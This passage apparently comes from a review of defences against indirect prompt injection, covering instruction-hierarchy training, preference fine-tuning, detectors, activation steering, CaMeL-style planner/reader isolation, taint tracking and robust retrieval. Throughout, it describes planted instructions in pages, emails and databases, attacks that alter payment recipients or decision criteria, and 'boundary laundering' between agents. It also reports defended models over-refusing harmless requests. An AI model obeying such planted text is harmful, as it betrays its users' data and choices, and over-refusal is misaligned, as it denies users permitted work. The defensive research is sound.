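The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, it followed the instruction more than half the time, and a warning in the prompt barely helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

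Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against relying on delimiters because an attacker who knows them can imitate them.

It is less clear why marking works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. This version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model, and the researchers expected it to do poorly against attacks in some languages. If that is the explanation, marking works more by disguising the instruction than by showing the model where the text came from. That would fit Ye and colleagues' finding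 that models identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds.

### Training a ranking of authority

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in a web page or tool result.

In some training examples, the lower-ranked instruction fitted the higher-ranked one. To make these, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the other examples, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For web pages, a second model planted injections in search results and earned a reward whenever it confused the first model. The correct answer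 was the one the first model had given without the injection.

Protection against users extracting the developer's instructions improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused harmless requests more often. This training always carries that risk, because a model that never followed lower-ranked text would defeat every injection but be of little use.

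#### The 2026 version

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each exercise has a high-ranked rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. An attacking model drafts a message meant to make the model being trained break the rule, tests it, and revises it several times. The last draft goes into the slot, and a short program checks whether the trained model's answer obeys the rule.

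OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training exercises with simple rules, so a failure shows that the model misjudged which instruction ranks higher, not that the task was too hard. A program grades the answers because a judge model can make mistakes. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails them if it refuses.

| Test of GPT-5-Mini | Before training | After training |
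|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's own prompt injection test, attacks resisted | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test of injection and conflicting instructions | 88% | 91% |
| Exercises that paid human attackers managed to break | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score comes from a fixed set of attacks. People who could keep revising their attacks still succeeded in about one exercise in nine. Without the exercises on harmless requests, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

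#### What a ranking cannot settle

Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure that starts with every possible answer and goes through the roles from highest to lowest:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer is left; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of answers that the higher-ranked roles allow, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions. The model keeps only the answers that are in both sets. If there are none, it ignores the next role's instructions.

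Suppose a user asks which kettle to buy, and a seller's page includes an instruction for AI readers to rank the plastic one first. A single answer can satisfy both requests. The ranking of instructions only resolves conflicts, so on its own it would let the seller's instruction determine the recommendation, unless the model reads the user's request as ruling out outside influence. OpenAI covers this case with a separate default that instructions in tool results are only information, and Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore.

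Agents may also need more levels of instruction priority than current training provides. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five levels that treats violations of the highest ones as more serious. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests models on more levels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% of cases right, and GPT-5.4 got 39.4%. GPT-5.4's predecessor, GPT-5, had scored over 99% on tests with two levels.

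The software must also tag each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives more influence to whatever carries a privileged tag. A model that followed the ranking perfectly would therefore still be vulnerable to "Summarize with AI" buttons, because their requests carry the user's tag.

### Training on paired answers

StruQ and its successor SecAlign focus on the boundary between instructions and data. Both use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) describes how each works. StruQ reserves special markers for an instruction channel and a data channel, then trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. SecAlign gives the model an input containing an injection and trains it to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the injection.

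SecAlign learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). The standard DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is for one pair

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The input is x, the preferred, safe answer is y⁺ and the rejected, unsafe answer is y⁻. The model being trained gives an answer with probability π, and the original model gives it with probability π₀. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the safe answer becomes more likely than it was in the original model, or the unsafe one less likely.

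At the start of training, π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to about 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only correct answers, whereas this method also pushes the model away from a specific wrong one.

Liu and colleagues tested the StruQ and SecAlign defences on judging whether emails were spam, comments toxic and reviews negative. An attack combining several standard tricks reversed 11–18% of correct judgements with StruQ and 1–12% with SecAlign. In one case, a longer and more gradual attack reversed 84.8% of judgements about spam with SecAlign.

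#### Learning what attacks look like

Models achieve some of this resistance by also refusing harmless requests. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions, neither containing an attack, in one prompt and measured how often models refused to answer each. The table gives the results for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question | Correct on the second question |
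|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

In the training data, the injected task usually comes after the real one. A model can therefore score well by ignoring whatever comes last, which is much easier to learn than identifying who wrote it. This rule is right when the later task comes from a web page, but it also makes the model ignore the second half of a user's request.

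Single words had a similar effect. Adding a word common in attacks, such as "override", to a harmless prompt raised refusals by up to 50%, while adding a random technical term did not. Accuracy also fell by up to 40% on topics missing from the defence's training data. Both base models are old, and newer training methods may avoid some of these shortcuts. OpenAI's exercises on harmless requests are meant to do this. A similar overreaction might explain why Claude stopped recommending an honest earbud brand in Paeng's test.

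#### When a bigger collection of attacks trains a weaker defence

Developers often collect attacks automatically and retrain the model on those that work. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers from KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Zhejiang University and the University of Waterloo ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

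The team then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. When each copy faced the attack that worked best against it, the attacker took control of the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and of the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 (27.5%). Training on RL-Hammer's collection gave better protection in three of the team's four comparisons.

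The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it on other tasks. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so a tool can earn the reward by rewording the same trick. Training on thousands of successful attacks may therefore teach the model to resist only a few tricks.

A difference of eight tasks could be partly luck, and the two collections differed in more than size. The team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken the untrained model on all of them, so the result doesn't mean that training on attacks is worse than no training. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a more direct comparison, where adding attacks built on two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. It also reports that training one model to recognise injections in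 tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted in.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, on AgentDojo, a public test in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and workplace tasks. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%, so an agent can become more resistant without completing fewer ordinary tasks.

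### Separate detectors

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and have a second model, the detector, read outside text first. If the detector classifies a passage as an injection, the software removes the passage, discards the document or stops the task. This works with any assistant, including those whose models the developer cannot retrain.

Detectors usually learn from data in which attacks are far more common than in real use. *WARD* (2026), for example, describes a detector for web agents trained on 90,802 harmless examples and 86,783 malicious ones. A balanced mix helps a detector learn what attacks look like, but accuracy on such a mix is a poor guide to how many of its alarms would be genuine on the web.

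The following figures are invented to illustrate the problem. One page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections while wrongly flagging 1% of clean pages. In a million pages:

| | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an injection | 100 | 99 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, just under 1%. On a test set with the same mix of clean and injected pages as WARD's training data, about 99% of this detector's alarms would be real. For half of its alarms on the web to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one clean page in 10,000. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 124,000 in Common Crawl. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real.

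The effect of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on what the software does after an alarm. A search assistant that silently skips 1% of clean pages can use other pages instead. An agent that reads ten pages per task and stops at every alarm would interrupt nearly 10% of harmless tasks, and its user would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Tests on agents show the same trade-off. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tested three detectors, with delimiters for comparison, on 180 AgentDojo attacks against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights OpenAI model.

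| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% |
| DeBERTa detector | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% |

The two strictest detectors blocked nearly all attacks but roughly halved the work the agent could do when nobody was attacking it. PromptGuard-2 did not reduce that work, but it missed many attacks. During attacks, the agent finished 31% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard-2 but 55% with no defence, presumably because the filter discards the whole flagged email, including information the user needs.

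### Checking which instructions the model intends to follow

A detector may flag a professor's email telling students to submit their homework because it contains an instruction, even though the email is harmless if the assistant only summarises it. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents IntentGuard, which therefore checks which instructions the model is about to follow. The system works on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and it has three steps.

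First, the software begins the model's reasoning with a sentence saying that the model will list the instructions it needs to follow, so the model continues with the list. When the model finishes reasoning, the software has it revise the list, in case the reasoning has changed which instructions it will follow. An example in the prompt shows the model how to include even a malicious instruction that it has only just decided to follow.

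Second, the software finds the source of each listed instruction by comparing its words with overlapping stretches of the context. Third, if an instruction came from outside text, the software either asks the user for confirmation or blanks out that text and runs the model again.

| Model and test | Standard attacks, without / with IntentGuard | Adaptive attacks, without / with IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|
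| Qwen3-32B, AgentDojo | 46.8% / 4.3% | 72.3% / 9.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, AgentDojo | 49.1% / 5.1% | 73.1% / 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Mind2Web (web browsing) | 46.2% / 5.2% | 100% / 8.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, Mind2Web (web browsing) | 48.3% / 6.1% | 72.6% / 10.9% |

Ordinary performance dropped only for Qwen3-32B on Mind2Web, from 84% to 81%. IntentGuard also raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, but with so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. As the detector example shows, most alarms can be false even when that rate is much lower.

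The method relies on the model listing its intentions honestly. Kang and colleagues compared the lists with what Qwen3-32B did under attack. The model carried out 30.2% of all the instructions in the test, from users and attackers together, but left more than a third of those it carried out (10.9% of all instructions) off its lists. The method also requires a developer to insert text into the model's reasoning, which companies that sell access to closed models usually do not allow.

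### Steering the model's internal activity

CounterSteer, which Russinovich developed at Microsoft, looks for a model's intention in its activations rather than asking the model what it intends. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Russinovich compared pairs of cases that differed only in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction associated with following embedded instructions.

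A direction can be associated with obedience without causing it. Russinovich therefore kept one only if subtracting it reduced obedience and, where there was room for an increase, adding it raised obedience. Most candidates failed the screening. In use, the software subtracts the surviving direction from every token in a tool's output, at a few layers:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

In this formula, h is the original activation, d is the direction, and σ is the typical spread of activations along d. The dose, α, sets how much to subtract, in units of σ. The rest of the formula restores the activation to its original length. The software applies the formula to all outside text, harmless or not, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool. It does not apply the formula to the developer's or user's messages.

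| Model | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, undefended | With CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

CounterSteer adds no text and needs no retraining, but each model needs its own direction, and the developer must have access to the model's internals. It also reduces performance on some tasks more than the table shows. With CounterSteer, GLM-4.5-Air kept only 78.8% of its normal performance on AgentDyn, a harder test with open-ended tasks.

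CounterSteer is much weaker when an attacker keeps the action the user requested and changes only a detail, such as the recipient of a payment. When Russinovich searched over 24 wordings on gpt-oss-20b, at least one got past CounterSteer in 13 of 18 cases with a changed detail, compared with 3 of 18 where the attacker wanted a different action. A version of the model trained with SecAlign failed in only one of the 18 changed-detail cases, though its training had included similar wordings. Russinovich found that the detail was determined as the model wrote it, too late for an edit to the incoming text to remove the attacker's influence.

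### When the task stays the same but the criteria change

Liu and colleagues found that defences against injections that change a model's task often miss injections that change its decision criteria. These injections reversed 47–59% of correct judgements under StruQ and 15–55% under SecAlign.

The models still performed their assigned tasks. In a related test, Gemma-3-27B followed the developer's additional instructions, such as using a particular output format, about 98% of the time while accepting the planted criteria. A developer who checked only whether the model had kept to its task would have seen almost nothing wrong. Under the older attacks, the model followed those instructions less than half the time.

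This gap matters most for advice, because an assistant that gives a biased recommendation is still doing what the user asked. If the assistant accepts from the plastic kettle's page that low weight is what makes a good kettle, it still compares the kettles, ranks them and gives reasons, so a monitor that looks for out-of-place actions finds none. The assistant may not have followed any injected instruction either, since claims about what matters in a kettle are ordinary information on a shopping page, and a model that ignored all such claims could not give advice.

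Liu and colleagues' tasks also had correct answers, so the researchers could count the reversed judgements. The same kind of bias is harder to measure when a user asks which kettle is best, because that question has no agreed correct answer.

One promising signal of an attack is the model's attention, a measure of how much it draws on each part of the context. In Liu and colleagues' tests, planted criteria drew attention away from the original instruction less than the older attacks did, but still enough to separate most attacked inputs from clean ones. They tested this only on classification, and a long, honest product review might also draw attention away from a short question.

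Users can help by stating their own criteria. If someone asks for a steel kettle that boils quickly, planted criteria would contradict theirs, and authority training teaches models to resolve such contradictions. In Paeng's earbud test, telling the models which features to judge by restored some of the recommendations that the honest brand had lost.

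## System designs that limit what an injection can do

Trained models and filters still let some injections through, so developers also assume that the model will sometimes obey one and build the surrounding software so that little harm results. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to ensure that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. In *Information-flow control*, Microsoft advises developers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything its user could ask for.

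### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an assistant only the data and permissions required for its current task. An assistant that summarises product reviews doesn't need access to a mailbox, and one that pays bills might be limited to paying verified contacts. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they still apply when an injection changes the model's behaviour.

Progent, a system from 2025, checks every tool call against rules of this kind. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed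 about 15 times as many model calls. The small model probably explains some of the drop in completed tasks and some of the extra calls, since it also had to write Progent's rules, a job the developers had given to GPT-4o.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only search for and move files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

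### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the assistant's work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never receives outside text. A quarantined reader processes that text but has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's output only by a variable name, and ordinary software fills in the value when it carries out an action.

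CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, has the planner write a complete program before the system opens anything from outside. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John, a task that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use to illustrate this design. The program might be:

```
events = read_calendar("today")
schedule = reader("Format this as a schedule", events)
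send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=schedule)
```

1. The planner reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes the program. It has not seen the calendar.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the calendar entries as `events` and labels them with their source and the people allowed to read them.
3. The reader formats the entries. If an outsider's invitation contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the reader may obey it, but it can only return text. The interpreter carries the labels over to that text.
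4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the labels against a security policy. For example, a policy might block private data from going to someone with no right to read it.
5. If the check passes, the interpreter sends the email and the program ends.

The planted instruction cannot open a file or add a recipient, because no line of the program does either. It can still change the schedule John receives.

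#### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The agent's sequence of actions must follow a plan that depends only on trusted information, and the security policy must apply to every tool call. The planner writes a program P from the user's request u alone, and the interpreter then runs P on the outside data d. An attacker who controls d can change values in the program and influence which existing branch runs, but cannot add a branch. This holds no matter how badly the attacker fools the model that reads d. It does not hold if the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, because the planner then treats that text as trusted.

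According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kinds it covers succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. CaMeL's developers also showed that private information could leak through side channels, indirect signs such as whether the program stopped with an error.

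The loss of seven percentage points probably understates the loss in less predictable work. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues point out that a fixed plan can fail for harmless reasons, such as missing software. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They argue that general-purpose agents must be able to replan, even though outside text can then influence the new plan. When a model has to approve the change, they would show it only a short, structured description, never the outside text itself.

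Planning ahead is especially hard for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average plan for these agents had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, while plans for AgentDojo had about five tool calls and four branches.

A less rigid option is to let the agent work normally but check its actions against a list that an isolated planner has drawn up from the user's request. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) reports that this cut attack success from 72.8% to 0% on the fixed set of attacks in InjecAgent, a public test, with false alarms in 1.49% of cases.

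### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and describe six patterns for doing so. CaMeL's pattern is the fifth in this table.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, though the model cannot use them either |
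| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the details of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which the system then combines with the others | Misreport its own document |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools directs a reader without tools | Falsify the reader's output |
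| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, which may call on readers | Falsify the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the step before the removal, such as a database query |

Unlike the other designs, context minimisation guards against injections in the user's own message. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a search for current offers, and the software then deletes the message, so the instruction cannot affect the quote.

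### When agents pass work to one another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but in many systems one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker over Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

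The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their plans. But the coordinator's request to the third agent, whose job was to send messages, included the summary with the planted instruction still in it. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents.

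The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Because the last two figures are so close, the database attack is better evidence than the test scores that multi-CaMeL is needed. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the drop was modest for the strongest models.

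### Tracking where data came from

Labels can also protect an agent that decides what to do as it goes along. Security researchers call data from an untrusted source tainted, and they try to keep it away from sensitive actions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft, developed FIDES, which gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may see it. Anything the agent produces is labeled untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it.

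Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who should not see them. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of its next reply are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't let the agent send Marco the reply without asking Alex, whether Marco planted an instruction, asked innocently or never mentioned the figures.

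*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) also describes an agent that handles bug reports on GitHub. A public report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The agent may be fooled into reading the file, but doing so marks everything the agent now holds as private, so the software blocks it from posting a public comment. The software would also block the agent from changing a file, because the agent has read an untrusted report.

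This caution can interfere with legitimate work. After one untrusted page enters the context, the agent remains tainted for the rest of the task unless the developer removes the page. The software can ask the user to approve blocked actions, but users often approve such requests without understanding them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), however, agents that used tracking needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human decisions than one that did not, and completed the same share of tasks. A planner that chose its steps to avoid policy violations needed up to 2.9 times fewer.

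### Why isolation protects actions better than advice

Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant for the best-rated laptop under $900. The planner writes a program that sends a separate reader to each of three product pages. Each reader may return only the price, the rating out of 5 and the warranty length, and the software rejects anything that isn't a number. The program removes laptops that cost too much and recommends the one with the highest rating, breaking ties by warranty length.

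| Laptop | Price | Warranty | True rating | Rating the reader returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $840 | 24 months | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| B | $790 | 12 months | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| C | $760 | 12 months | 3.2 | 4.9 |

The seller of laptop C has planted a command to order ten laptops and send the user's home address to the seller. The reader can't pass this command on through three number fields, and it has no tools to carry it out. But the seller can also use the page to instruct the reader to return a rating of 4.9, or can display that false rating as fact. The software would reject a rating of 49 but accepts 4.9 as an ordinary value, so the assistant recommends C instead of A.

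The design still prevents C's seller from lowering A's rating, because each reader sees only one page. The seller could do so if a single reader handled all three pages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for product reviews, and note that an injected review then achieves no more than a favourable fake one could. The drawback is that the three fields leave out details such as a noisy fan or an awkward keyboard.

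Tracking which data is untrusted does not help much here. The false rating of 4.9 is labeled untrusted, but so are the genuine ratings of 4.4 and 4.1, and a rule against untrusted data would block all three. In the calendar task, the user's request already settled who should receive the email, so the system could ignore anything an outsider wrote about recipients. But a user who asks which laptop to buy wants the answer to depend on what outsiders have written.

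Isolation therefore protects an action best when the user has already specified its important details. If the laptop program also bought the laptop it picked, the false rating would make it buy the wrong one, even though the user had authorised every step. A price cap or a final confirmation would limit the loss, but the program would still pick the wrong laptop.

Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this problem. Microsoft likewise suggests that developers don't need FIDES when the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That is sensible for an assistant that suggests films, but much less so for one that answers patients' questions, because models readily passed on dangerous advice in Lee and colleagues' simulated consultations.

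### Answering from each source separately

One way to protect advice is to limit how far any single source can influence the answer. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately. It then combines the answers in one of two ways:

- It collects the keywords from each answer, counting a word only once per answer. The model writes the final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.
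- It builds the final answer one token at a time, combining the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token when it reads each group. No probability can exceed 1, so a malicious group has limited weight.

For example, suppose ten passages are about the world's highest mountain. Six lead the model to answer "Everest", three contain nothing useful and a planted one leads it to answer "Fuji". If the system keeps only keywords that appear in at least three answers, it discards "Fuji" however persuasive the planted passage is.

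#### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee applies to one question at a time. It holds at level τ if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every answer r′ that the attacker can cause

Here, a is the correct answer, M measures the quality of the system's answer, and the attacker may insert up to k′ passages with any content, in any position. For questions with a right or wrong answer, τ = 1 means that no such insertion can make the system answer wrongly.

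On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of questions, and it answered 71% correctly without an attack. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no guarantee for any question. In tests of actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%, so it often gave the right answer even where Xiang and colleagues could not prove that it would. The three models they used are now old, and most of their tests allowed only one malicious passage among ten. The main FORGE test altered three pages, which exceeds that limit.

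The guarantee also requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. Suppose one owner truthfully reports that laptop A's hinge breaks within a year, and no other page mentions it. RobustRAG would probably drop the report as it would a rival's lie, and nothing in the retrieved pages shows which it is.

Recommendations raise a further difficulty because they have no agreed correct answer. Combining separate answers may still make a recommendation harder to manipulate, but there is no proof of how much harder.

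#### Later versions

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for the largest group of documents that agree with one another, and gives more weight to those that rank higher in the search results or have better reliability scores. This weighting could preserve a fact that appears only in one very reliable source, but it could also help an attacker who reaches the top of the results. Xiang and colleagues had left search rank out of their method because attackers can manipulate it. Luo and Chen found that the top result was usually a page open to public contributions, which supports that caution.

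*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws many overlapping sets of three passages and combines what the model extracts from each set. Its standard test poisons one of eight retrieved passages (20%, rounded down). *RAGSentinel* (2026) also aims for a provable form of consensus, and compares its method with others such as AstuteRAG, which weighs retrieved documents against what the model learned in training. AstuteRAG's approach would help little with a laptop released last week, because the model would have learned nothing about it in training.

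### Independent sources, provenance and trusted records

RobustRAG limits the number of malicious passages, but one seller can publish several. An assistant could instead require agreement between sources with different owners. This would weaken campaigns like the one for the invented Apollo-9 watch. But websites often hide who owns them, and honest sites may all repeat the same press release. The rule would also reject the hinge report until someone else confirmed it. FORGE's looser filter, which counted pages rather than owners, already hurt honest brands.

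An assistant that shows provenance, meaning where each claim came from, would keep the hinge report and let the user judge it. It could say that one owner reported the fault and link to the review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this approach for their product recommender and find several weaknesses. Users have to read the quoted reviews and may need to count how many support each point. A quotation can show that the chosen product meets a requirement, but it does not explain why the assistant did not choose another product. Sellers can also write reviews that make good quotations.

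A citation may be wrong if the model writes it. For a chatbot about medicines, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the model only find the relevant parts of a leaflet, which the software then displays word for word. This guarantees that the text comes from the leaflet. The user's prompt could still influence which parts the model selects, and the model might leave out a warning about who should not take the drug.

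An assistant can also check claims against records that sellers cannot edit. For the three laptops, it could take the price from the shop's own database, the warranty from the manufacturer's terms, and the rating from a retailer that accepts reviews only from buyers. The false 4.9 rating would fail this check unless C's seller had also arranged fake purchases. But no official record covers keyboard comfort, and a new company's product may be missing from every record. The hinge report would also fail, because a fault usually reaches an official list only after many people have reported it. The assistant would lose less information by labelling such a claim "unconfirmed" than by deleting it.

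### What companies have put into products

By 2026 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had all released protections based on some of these ideas, mainly for actions and private data.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. It includes the quarantined reader and, by default, hides untrusted tool results from the main model. However, if a developer forgets to label a tool, it treats data from that tool as trusted and public. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for the coding agent Copilot CLI. Users have to switch this version on, and it enforces policies for only some of GitHub's own tools.

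Google's Chrome browser has an agent called auto browse, which completes tasks on websites. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes a second model that can veto the agent's actions and calls the design "partially inspired" by CaMeL. This critic sees a description of each proposed action but not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Chrome still lacks CaMeL's guarantee, because its main model reads web pages, which CaMeL's planner does not, and the critic can make mistakes.

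Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task and requires the user's approval before a financial transaction. The planned design keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also act, but the first release had only the second list (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The critic checks whether an action serves the user's goal. It would probably stop an agent that opened the user's bank account while shopping for a T-shirt, but it might miss one that added the wrong T-shirt to the basket, the kind of swap that worked best in Wang, Li and colleagues' shop.

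OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that makes it harder for ChatGPT to send data out, for instance by limiting web browsing to stored copies of pages. It may also stop ChatGPT from displaying images, the route that EchoLeak used to take data from Copilot. OpenAI launched the setting for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts from June, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's current documentation, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer inaccurate. The setting leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged, so it would not remove a planted preference, but it turns off shopping research and shopping agents.

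## How well defended assistants hold up in tests

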